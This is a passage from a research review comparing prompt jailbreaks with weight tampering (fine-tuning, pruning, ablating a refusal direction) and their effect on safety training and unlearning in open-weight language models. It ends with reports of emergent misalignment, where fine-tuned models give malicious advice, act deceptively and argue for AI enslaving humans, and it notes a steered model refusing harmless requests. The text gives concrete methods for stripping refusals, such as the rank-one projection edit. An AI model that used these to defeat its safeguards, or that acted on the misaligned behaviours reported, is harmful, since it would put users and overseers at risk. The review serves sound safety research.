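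The equivalence holds for one input at a time, so it does not imply that weight attacks are always easier. On another input x′, the matrix Wε xᵀ/‖x‖² shifts the output by Wε(xᵀx′)/‖x‖², which is zero if x′ is at right angles to x. An attacker who fine-tunes a model wants one change that works on every harmful request, while an attacker who writes prompts can adapt the wording to each request. A single ΔW can produce any chosen shifts on n linearly independent inputs, but it may need rank n. Whether a small change is enough for all requests depends on how much the model's internal representations of them have in common.

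Real prompts act on a layer through the tokens that come before it in the text. In each block of a transformer, the design behind current language models, an attention layer combines information from earlier tokens and passes the result to a small neural network called an MLP. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect of a context on this network is equivalent to a rank-one change in its weights. Let A(x) be the attention output for the token x alone, A(C, x) the output when the context C precedes it, and W the first matrix of the MLP. The smallest weight change that reproduces the effect of the context is

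ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ/‖A(x)‖².

This is the formula for the linear layer again, with A(x) replacing the input and the shift caused by the context replacing ε. Blocks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also require changing a bias vector.

Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression problems. The model with changed weights and no context matched the original model with the context to about one part in a million. They also fine-tuned the MLP weights on the examples from the context. Fine-tuning and the context reduced the error in similar ways, and the weight changes from fine-tuning pointed in similar directions to the ones that replaced the context.

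The weight change depends on the token x, so no single fixed change reproduces a context's effect exactly. Dherin and colleagues fitted one matrix to as many as 100 tokens by least squares, and its error on new tokens fell as they used more tokens for the fit. They used a one-block model on regression problems, so the result is weak evidence about harmful requests to a chatbot. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the theory to other positions and blocks, but left models trained on language to future work.

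If the same account holds for chatbots, a prompt attack is a weight attack limited at each token to changes that some context can produce. Adversarial training on prompts would cover some of these changes. Its protection could then carry over to fine-tuning that changes the weights in similar ways, but the theory gives no reason to expect protection against other changes.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

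The formal argument leaves open whether nearby weights are in fact unsafe. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) looked for an answer by comparing the outputs of aligned chat models with those of the pretrained models they were built from. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. When the team forced the pretrained Llama-2-7B to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training.

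A developer can make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin. To see whether safety training does this, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the aligned and the pretrained model at each token of harmful answers. KL divergence is zero where two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as they differ. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later. They attribute this to how models are trained. People who write example answers do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the later tokens of a harmful answer, so it receives almost no penalty there.

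The same concentration appeared when the team attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. The loss and the gradient were largest on the first tokens of each answer. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

They then trained a version of the model to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. Its training data included 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the cases, the model learned to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Those tokens belong to the input x in f(x; θ), so this is still training in prompt space. The table gives the attack success rates before and after this training.

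| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised token strings (GCG) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on "obedient agent" examples | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries (harmless) | 23.4% | 2.1% |
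| Fine-tuning on database queries (harmless) | 15.4% | 3.8% |

These results count against the strictest reading of the coverage hypothesis, which predicts that extra training on inputs makes no difference after fine-tuning. The deepened model lost much less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. After fine-tuning on harmful data, however, it still complied with more than half of the requests, and the improvement was far smaller than against supplied openings. The experiment suggests that shallow changes account for much of the weakness, particularly when safety is lost by accident, but that something else also contributes when the attack is deliberate.

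Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective to keep the model's probabilities close to those of the aligned model, with a strong constraint on the first five tokens and a weak one afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then raised the attack success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 86.2% when the constraint was weak on every token. A strong constraint on every token held the rate to 0.5%, but it also prevented the model from learning from harmless data. The model scored 2.1% on school mathematics problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method suits companies that run fine-tuning for customers, but anyone who holds the weights can leave the constraint out.

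Methods that extend safety training deeper into the output have improved since. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Across three models, a staged method suppressed unsafe answers about three times as much as standard DPO did. Between tokens 20 and 100, mean suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resisted supplied openings better. These results measure resistance to inputs, not to fine-tuning.

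The shallowness may also be limited to the model's output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations distinguish harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is weak at the answer's own tokens but strong at the formatting tokens that normally open the model's turn, when the researchers insert these partway through the answer. So a model can keep writing a harmful answer while its activations still distinguish it from a harmless one.

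### Refusal in a small part of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that produce refusals. For each weight w, they computed the average of |w · ∂ℓ/∂w|, where ℓ is the loss on a set of example answers. This score estimates how much the loss would change if w were set to zero. They computed it once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary helpful answers, and picked the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for helpfulness.

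Removing the weights most important for refusals, without regard to helpfulness, made Llama2-7B-chat unsafe but also cut its average accuracy on six tasks from 0.58 to about 0.35. Removing only the weights that mattered for refusals but not for helpfulness, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% and left accuracy above 0.5. A similar procedure on ranks, the rank-one pieces that add up to a weight matrix, needed to remove fewer than 100 of 4,096. The judge only searched for refusal phrases, so a high attack success rate means that the models stopped refusing, not necessarily that they gave useful harmful answers.

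Wei and colleagues tested whether protecting the few weights that refusals seem to depend on would protect the model. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest on harmless examples from Alpaca.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

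Freezing the safety-critical weights helped against fine-tuning on 10 examples but hardly at all against 50 or more. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. The pruning results support the view that safety training changes little in the model, but the freezing results show that this cannot be the whole explanation. Many different weight changes make a model comply with harmful requests, and blocking the most obvious ones leaves the others available. This fits both the coverage hypothesis and the view that no defence can withstand someone who can change most of a model's weights. Both experiments used only Llama-2 chat models.

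### Refusal along one direction

In many chat models, one small weight change can stop refusals of all harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. At each layer and position, they subtracted the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

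Let r̂ be that direction, scaled to length one. The researchers removed it from every activation x by computing

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx,

and the models, which had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, now complied with many of them. Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. In one case, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

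Someone with the weights can permanently remove the direction r̂ by replacing each matrix W that writes into the residual stream with W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW. This rank-one edit gives exactly the same outputs as removing the direction from the activations, and it needs no gradient-based training or examples of harmful answers. On 159 HarmBench requests, the edited Qwen models complied with 78–84%, compared with 7–9.5% for the unedited models.

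Llama-2 models behaved differently from other model families. With the developers' default system prompt, the edited 7B model complied with 22.6% of requests and the 70B model with 4.4%. Without that prompt, the rates were 79.9% and 62.9%. An attacker who runs the model can leave the prompt out, but its effect shows that the edit did not remove everything that makes these models refuse. Arditi and colleagues think the wording of the prompt alone does not explain the difference between model families.

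Adversarial prompts and weight changes both seem to act on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues report that optimised token strings work by suppressing this direction as it passes between token positions. Training against such strings might strengthen the direction, but that would not make it harder to remove with this edit, because the projection deletes the whole component along r̂ however large it is. In the toy model, an attacker who sets a to zero defeats the weights (10, 1) as surely as (1, 0.1). Shah and colleagues' activation defence has a similar weakness.

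Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ, although the directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. Steering along any of them had much the same effect, which the paper attributes to a shared core plus features specific to each kind. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, so it can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal.

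These findings favour the explanation that safety training makes a small change, mostly in the link between recognising harm and refusing. They do not show that training on prompts has to produce such a small, localised change. Arditi and colleagues studied models that had received their developers' standard safety training, and did not compare models with more or less adversarial training on prompts.

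### The pull of pretraining

Another explanation is that safety training uses much less data than pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) measured how well a model fits a dataset by how far the model can compress it, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each dataset changes inversely with the dataset's size. If this relation were exactly proportional, a safety dataset a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data would lose its influence a thousand times as fast. The model would drift back towards its pretrained behaviour, which the paper calls elasticity. In the paper's experiments, elasticity grew with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data.

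This account competes with the coverage hypothesis because it applies to any safety training that uses little data. A defence trained against simulated weight changes would fade just as one trained on prompts would, unless it changed how the model responds to further training. The theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and cost prevented the researchers from testing elasticity through every phase of pretraining and alignment.

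Qi and colleagues' results suggest that harmful fine-tuning does more than return a model to its pretrained state. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, while the chat model gave them to 88.9% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. If fine-tuning only returned the chat model to its pretrained state, it would not become more harmful than the pretrained model. The comparison is imperfect because pretrained models often fail to answer instructions at all, which lowers their harmfulness rate for reasons unrelated to safety. Elasticity better explains the effects of harmless fine-tuning, where nothing in the data teaches the model to comply.

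### Curvature and harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety, which is hard to explain if safety depends on only a small part of the weights. A random change to a model with seven billion weights would have about one part in 70 million of its squared length inside any given set of 100 directions, so it should almost always miss the part that matters for safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on curvature, the term H in the expansion above.

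They assume that the aligned model is optimal for each safety skill, such as refusing harmful requests. The gradient term then disappears, and the damage from a small change is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the model's answers on the safety examples change as its weights move in each direction. Their theory requires F to be large in a few sensitive directions and close to zero in the rest.

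The sensitive directions matter only if fine-tuning moves into them. Let u be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and C its matrix of second derivatives. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−tu + (t²/2)Cu.

If u is almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, the model seems safe at the start. But the path of fine-tuning bends as the gradient changes, and the second term can point into those directions. The distance travelled into them then grows with t², and the damage, which depends on the square of that distance, grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by about 16. The theorem holds only early in training and only if the bending, which the paper calls curvature coupling, is strong enough.

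Springer and colleagues confirmed that F has a few large values and many small ones in the models they examined. They also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the results for five of the datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
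|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The paper concludes that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but its figures include exceptions. On Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics problems did not change the harmfulness score. The paper also reports an overlap score, which measures how far each weight change extends into the sensitive directions. For full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the safe ones, but it missed a set of 100 Alpaca examples that another method had selected as damaging. For LoRA, it showed no clear relationship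 with harm. Measuring the curvature coupling took too much computation, so the t⁴ law remains a theoretical prediction.

An earlier result from Qi and colleagues also casts doubt on the claim that damage is inevitable. They found that most of the harm from fine-tuning on harmless data came at the very start of training. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1% within 10 gradient steps, and the rate was only 25.5% after more than 600. In a separate comparison, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps cut the final rate from 23.4% to 3.8% without hurting summarisation. This looks more like damage from a few oversized early steps than a slow drift into sensitive directions. The gradual start did not protect against harmful examples, which still produced a rate of 89.4%.

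Researchers also disagree about whether the loss around the safety behaviour of an aligned model is sharp or flat. Springer and colleagues describe it as sharp, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that alignment flattens it and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrates sharpness again in the MLPs of the last layers. The paper finds that this leaves the model's internal representation of safety intact but disrupts the step that turns it into a refusal, consistent with evidence that models can still register harm while complying. It also finds that fine-tuning can break safety without the unusual, conflicting examples that earlier work had blamed.

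Both accounts explain why a model can lose its refusals without being attacked, and place the cause in how the loss changes around θ, which tests on prompts do not measure. They differ on what a defence must do. If Springer and colleagues are right, a defence that protects a fixed set of sensitive directions will fail as the training path bends towards them and the directions themselves shift. Simulating a limited set of weight changes during training might fall short for the same reason.

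## The same models tested with prompts and with changed weights

If the coverage hypothesis is right, developers can make a model more resistant to prompts without making it any more resistant to fine-tuning. Testing this requires attacking the same models in both ways, as Che and colleagues did with 74 models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In 65 of them, further training had suppressed knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The other nine were chat models, eight of which developers had trained to refuse harmful requests.

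Five of the attacks worked through the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, a similar search that doesn't use gradients, a version of PAIR, and a string the team wrote by hand. Six tampered with the model. Two of these perturbed its activations, either in the embeddings or in a deeper layer, and one pruned the model, deleting the 15% of weights that contributed least. The other three fine-tuned it. Benign fine-tuning used harmless text, and two adversarial runs, one with LoRA and one on all the weights, used data related to what the training had suppressed. Each attack used the same string or the same change to the model for every question, so a success more likely means that the model still has an ability than that the attacker forced a particular answer.

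### Unlearning as a test case

Refusal training teaches a model not to share knowledge it still has, while unlearning tries to remove the knowledge and leave the model's other abilities intact. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is safer, because a jailbreak could not elicit knowledge that had been removed. They had in mind companies that keep their weights secret, which can run unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before anyone uses it. A developer that publishes its weights cannot do this, because attackers can fine-tune the model after any unlearning the developer does.

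Li and colleagues built a test of dangerous knowledge with 4,157 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors to dangerous information, its components and closely related topics, so that publishing the test would not help an attacker. Random guessing scores 0.25 on the biology part, WMDP-Bio. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

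A low score is reassuring only if the model cannot easily do better. The model might have lost the knowledge, or it might have kept it but stopped using it on questions of this kind. If accuracy returns after a little training on texts that do not contain the answers, the model probably never lost the knowledge.

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each trained on 1,600 passages of hazardous biology to forget and up to 1,600 passages of ordinary text to retain. They saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during each run, which gave 64 models, and added one that the developers of a method called TAR had released. They rated each model M′ against the original M by

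score = ([W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]) / [W(M) − W(random)],

where W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio and U is an average of three tests of general ability. Half the weight in U goes to MT-Bench, which rates long written answers and so is the only one of the three to measure fluency. A model that falls to chance on WMDP-Bio and keeps all its other abilities scores 1, and the original model scores 0.

### What each kind of attack recovered

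The table shows the best-scoring version from each method. The three middle columns give accuracy on WMDP-Bio before any attack, after the most successful prompt attack, and after the most successful tampering attack. The last column gives the MT-Bench score on a scale from 0 to 1, where the lowest possible score is 0.1 according to *Model Tampering Evals*, the page where LLM GAT released its models.

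| Method | What the training does | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No unlearning | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss on hazardous text and lowers it on ordinary text | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on hazardous text | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU + latent adversarial training | Does the same while an attacker perturbs the activations | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
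| RepNoise | Pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | Imitates a model without the knowledge | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | Turns activations on hazardous text in an unrelated direction | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | Simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | Projects activations so as to damage performance on hazardous text | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

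Representation rerouting had the highest unlearning score, 0.96. It lowered the model's accuracy by 44 percentage points while barely reducing its general ability. The best prompt attack recovered two of those points, and the best tampering attack recovered 40. For every method except TAR, tampering recovered between 31 and 47 points, while prompts recovered between 1 and 14. The smallest gains from prompts may not be recovered knowledge, since the best prompt also added five points to the original model, which had no knowledge removed.

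Resistance to prompts was a poor predictor of resistance to tampering. Prompts recovered eight points from RMU and only two from representation rerouting, but tampering recovered more from representation rerouting (40 points) than from RMU (31). ELM was the weakest against both. These comparisons fit the prediction that robustness to prompts does not lower harm after fine-tuning, although most of the methods trained on hazardous text rather than adversarial prompts. Like adversarial prompt training, they measured the loss at the current weights, so they did not train against changes to the weights.

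TAR is the only one of the eight methods that simulates fine-tuning during training, and the only one that tampering barely reversed. The coverage hypothesis predicts this, but TAR's MT-Bench score of 0.12 is near the bottom of the scale. Che and colleagues report that the model often struggled with basic fluency, and they therefore consider its resistance unremarkable. Damage alone probably doesn't explain the resistance, though, because gradient difference harmed fluency just as much and tampering still brought that model back to 0.67.

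One of the two versions of RMU adds latent adversarial training to the other, which allows a closer comparison. The added training made almost no difference to how much the attacks recovered. Prompts recovered seven points with it and eight without, and tampering recovered 32 with it and 31 without. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, had found that latent training made removed knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning. The comparison is not exact, because the version with latent training had unlearned less to begin with.

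The prompt scores are lower bounds. Nasr and colleagues broke Circuit Breakers, which also uses representation rerouting, with attacks designed for it. A stronger search for prompts might therefore have recovered more than two points here. The gap between the columns may also partly reflect the greater power of an attacker who controls the weights.

### Undoing unlearning in a few steps

Che and colleagues report that they could reliably reverse the best unlearning methods within 16 gradient steps, using at most 128 examples. Their list of settings does not quite match this, because it includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. The conclusion does not depend on those longer runs, since a single step on 64 texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

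That single-step run used biology papers from the part of the training data that the methods were supposed to preserve, not hazardous text. These papers probably did not contain the answers to the WMDP-Bio questions, and one step is very little training in which to learn them. Unlearning therefore most likely left the knowledge in the models and only made it harder to reach, a weakness it would share with refusal training.

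Li and colleagues reported that neither adversarial attacks nor linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) could recover the knowledge their unlearning method had removed. Neither test changes the weights, so a model could pass both and still regain that knowledge after one step of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also took much less computation than searching for prompts. Che and colleagues counted between 630 and 25,600 forward passes through the network for the automated prompt attacks, and between 1 and 16 for the fine-tuning attacks. The prompt they wrote by hand took none.

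### Models trained to refuse

The unlearning results do not show what happens to a model whose developers trained it to resist jailbreaks. For that, Che and colleagues took nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how far each attack raised the StrongREJECT score of their answers to harmful requests. Besides Meta's own model, the set included:

- two models with extra refusal training and one trained to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun;
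- a model with representation rerouting, which tends to answer harmful requests with incoherent text;
- a model with latent adversarial training, and the control model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to refuse without it;
- a version of TAR meant to keep refusing after fine-tuning;
- an "uncensored" model that its developer had trained to comply with everything.

At the time, the models trained with representation rerouting and latent adversarial training were among the most jailbreak-resistant open-weight models available. The adversarial fine-tuning runs used 16 to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers and lasted at most 16 steps. Tampering succeeded against every model trained to refuse. On eight of the nine models, the better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. The exception was the uncensored model, which had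 no refusals to remove. Hossain and colleagues also tampered with released models trained with representation rerouting, latent adversarial training and TAR, and at least one attack succeeded against each.

Refusal training against jailbreaks thus did not make these models safe after fine-tuning, but the coverage hypothesis is stronger, since it implies that such training does not help at all. The best test of this in the set would be to compare the two models from Sheshadri and colleagues, which differ mainly in whether the training perturbed the activations. However, Che and colleagues analyse the nine models as a group and do not isolate the effect of that difference. The clearest controlled case is still Qi and colleagues' deepened model, where the extra training did help.

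Cascade, a multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs that uses only prompts, also raised the nine models' compliance about as reliably as fine-tuning did. The models resisted single-turn attacks but were not robust to prompts in general, so their failure after fine-tuning does not show that a model can be fully robust to prompts and still fail when its weights change.

### Whether prompts and tampering exploit the same weakness

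Some researchers think that jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning attacks have a common target. *Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) assumes that both exploit the model's ability to refuse, and proposes to defend against both by separating the internal features that mark a request as harmful. If this assumption is right, training against prompts could also protect against fine-tuning by strengthening the shared mechanism.

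Che and colleagues looked for such a connection in the results for the 65 unlearned models. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of the eleven attacks, and entered the rise in the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy under that attack. They subtracted each column's average and multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score, so that badly unlearned models counted for less. They then applied principal component analysis, which replaces the columns with weighted combinations of them, ordered by how much of the variation between models each one captures. The first three combinations captured 89% of the variation.

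In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025), a co-author of the study, took this as evidence that the attacks exploit similar mechanisms. The number alone does not establish that prompt attacks and tampering attacks do. If all five prompt attacks measured one property of a model and all six tampering attacks measured another, unrelated one, two components would explain all the variation, but resistance to prompts would not predict resistance to tampering. The relevant evidence is which attacks' results vary together, and the first component mainly separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine.

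The correlations between attacks are consistent with this. Prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that resisted one tended to resist the rest. Perturbing activations, pruning and benign fine-tuning also correlated with the prompt attacks, and grouping the attacks by similarity placed pruning and benign fine-tuning with the prompt attacks that do not use gradients. Adversarial fine-tuning was less predictable. Its LoRA and full versions differed from each other more than the prompt attacks differed from the attacks on activations.

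Adversarial fine-tuning was instead useful as an upper estimate of how well prompt attacks would work. The better of its two versions matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also ran a prompt attack whose details most of the team did not know, and adversarial fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of 65. The results of pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with those of this attack, though more weakly.

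The team also checked whether tampering results help predict how badly a model will do under prompts. They fitted linear regressions on the attack results and tested them on models from unlearning methods left out of the fitting. With four attacks as predictors, including tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case results from 0.77 to 0.83. Including tampering attacks did not help predict the average success of prompt attacks, which other prompt attacks predicted best. Tampering success on WMDP-Bio also poorly predicted the models' results on a separate biology test from the Institute.

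Part of the common pattern may come from how the study measures success. A version of the model saved early in unlearning still answers most of the questions, so no attack can raise its accuracy much. A later version has more accuracy to recover, and many attacks will recover some of it. This alone would make the attacks' success rates correlate, even if each attack exploited a different weakness. Weighting the models by unlearning score only partly corrects for this. Che and colleagues acknowledge that eight versions from a single training run are not independent data points.

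The results for the nine refusal-tuned models were different but less reliable. Three components explained 96% of the variation, and all the attacks had the same sign in the first component, so the models seemed to differ mainly in general robustness. However, nine models allow at most eight components, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. The uncensored model may also have contributed to these results, because attacks can do little to increase compliance in a model that already complies. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and single-turn prompt attacks in this group, though tampering did correlate with Cascade.

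These results show that robustness to prompts and robustness to weight changes are at least partly related. They fit a weaker version of the coverage hypothesis, in which resistance to prompts goes along with resistance to mild or undirected weight changes, such as pruning or harmless fine-tuning, but offers much less protection against deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues' deepened model also resisted harmless fine-tuning better than harmful fine-tuning.

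A correlation across models also doesn't show what caused it. A thorough unlearning method may do well against both kinds of attack for reasons unrelated to prompt training. Only an experiment that varies prompt training and holds everything else fixed can show whether it moves a model along the shared component. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts made a version of GPT-4 already fine-tuned on partly harmful data even more harmful. This suggests that the two kinds of attack are not interchangeable, since combining them should otherwise add little.

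### Training on weight changes and testing with prompts

A protection that carries over from weights to prompts would also count against the strictest form of the hypothesis. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tested for this with Zephyr-7B-beta. They began with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that treats hazardous text as answers to avoid, and added an attacker who can move the weights a short distance:

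min_θ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} ℓ_f(θ + δ) + λℓ_r(θ) ].

Here ℓ_f falls as the model forgets the hazardous text, ℓ_r is the ordinary loss on text that it should retain, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacker chooses the weight change δ, of size at most ρ, that most undoes the forgetting. This is the adversarial training objective with the attack on the weights instead of the input, and it is known as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). For small ρ, the inner maximum is approximately ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖, so the training penalises both a high loss and a steep loss around the final weights. A variant called randomised smoothing averages the loss over random weight changes instead of taking the worst.

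Fan and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on small samples of the text that unlearning had targeted. They report one minus the WMDP-Bio accuracy. The table converts this back to accuracy, so lower figures mean better protection. An epoch is one pass through the fine-tuning data.

| Unlearning method | No attack | 20 examples, 1 epoch | 60 examples, 1 epoch | 20 examples, 3 epochs | General knowledge (MMLU) |
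|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| NPO + randomised smoothing | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

SAM slowed the return of the knowledge but did not stop it, and fine-tuning on 60 examples undid most of the benefit. SAM also helped when the fine-tuning data were news articles, mathematics problems or film reviews, all unrelated to the forgotten knowledge.

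When the same models were then given adversarial prefixes from an improved version of GCG, the one trained with plain NPO recovered a good deal of its WMDP-Bio accuracy, while those trained with SAM and with randomised smoothing recovered none. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the first tokens of the answer. Plain NPO left the probabilities of those tokens close to the original model's, while smoothing changed them much more. Qi and colleagues found the same shallowness in refusal training.

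So training against changes to the weights protected these models against prompts that were not used in training. The earlier calculation for a linear layer gives a reason to expect this, since a layer that is safe under every small weight change is also safe under the matching input changes. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) cites theoretical work that finds a duality between SAM and adversarial training on inputs. The experiment used one model and one kind of prompt attack, and it did not test whether training on prompts protects a model against changes to its weights.

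Casper argues that developers should make resistance to tampering a central goal even for models whose weights they keep secret, because fine-tuning brings out harmful abilities at least as well as any other known attack. By this reasoning, a model that withstands fine-tuning should also withstand prompts.

Results for defences built against fine-tuning do not support this. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers could jailbreak models protected by TAR and by a similar defence, SEAM, without fine-tuning, either by removing a refusal direction from the activations or by supplying the opening words of the answer. Both defences were trained to withstand particular fine-tuning attacks, which is a narrower aim than keeping the loss low under every small change to the weights.

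## Misalignment induced by examples in the prompt and by fine-tuning

The attacks described so far make a model fulfil harmful requests. A model can also misbehave when nobody asks for anything harmful, for instance by giving dangerous advice to a user who only says they are bored. Researchers can induce this misbehaviour by fine-tuning a model on bad examples or by putting them in its prompt. If safety training protects against prompts but not against changes to the weights, it should reduce the effect of examples in the prompt more than the effect of fine-tuning.

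### Emergent misalignment after fine-tuning

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. This broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it. Insecure code also did not cause it when the data gave a harmless reason for the flaws, such as teaching security, so the flawed code alone does not explain the effect.

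In these studies, a second language model usually rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected after seeing results, and about 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

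Data other than insecure code can also have this effect. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. In datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were incorrect.

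### Bad examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can also induce misalignment without changing the weights. Afonin and colleagues first showed this in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*. Schreiber and Goldstein summarise that paper's misalignment rates as 2–17% for medical and security examples and zero for insecure code.

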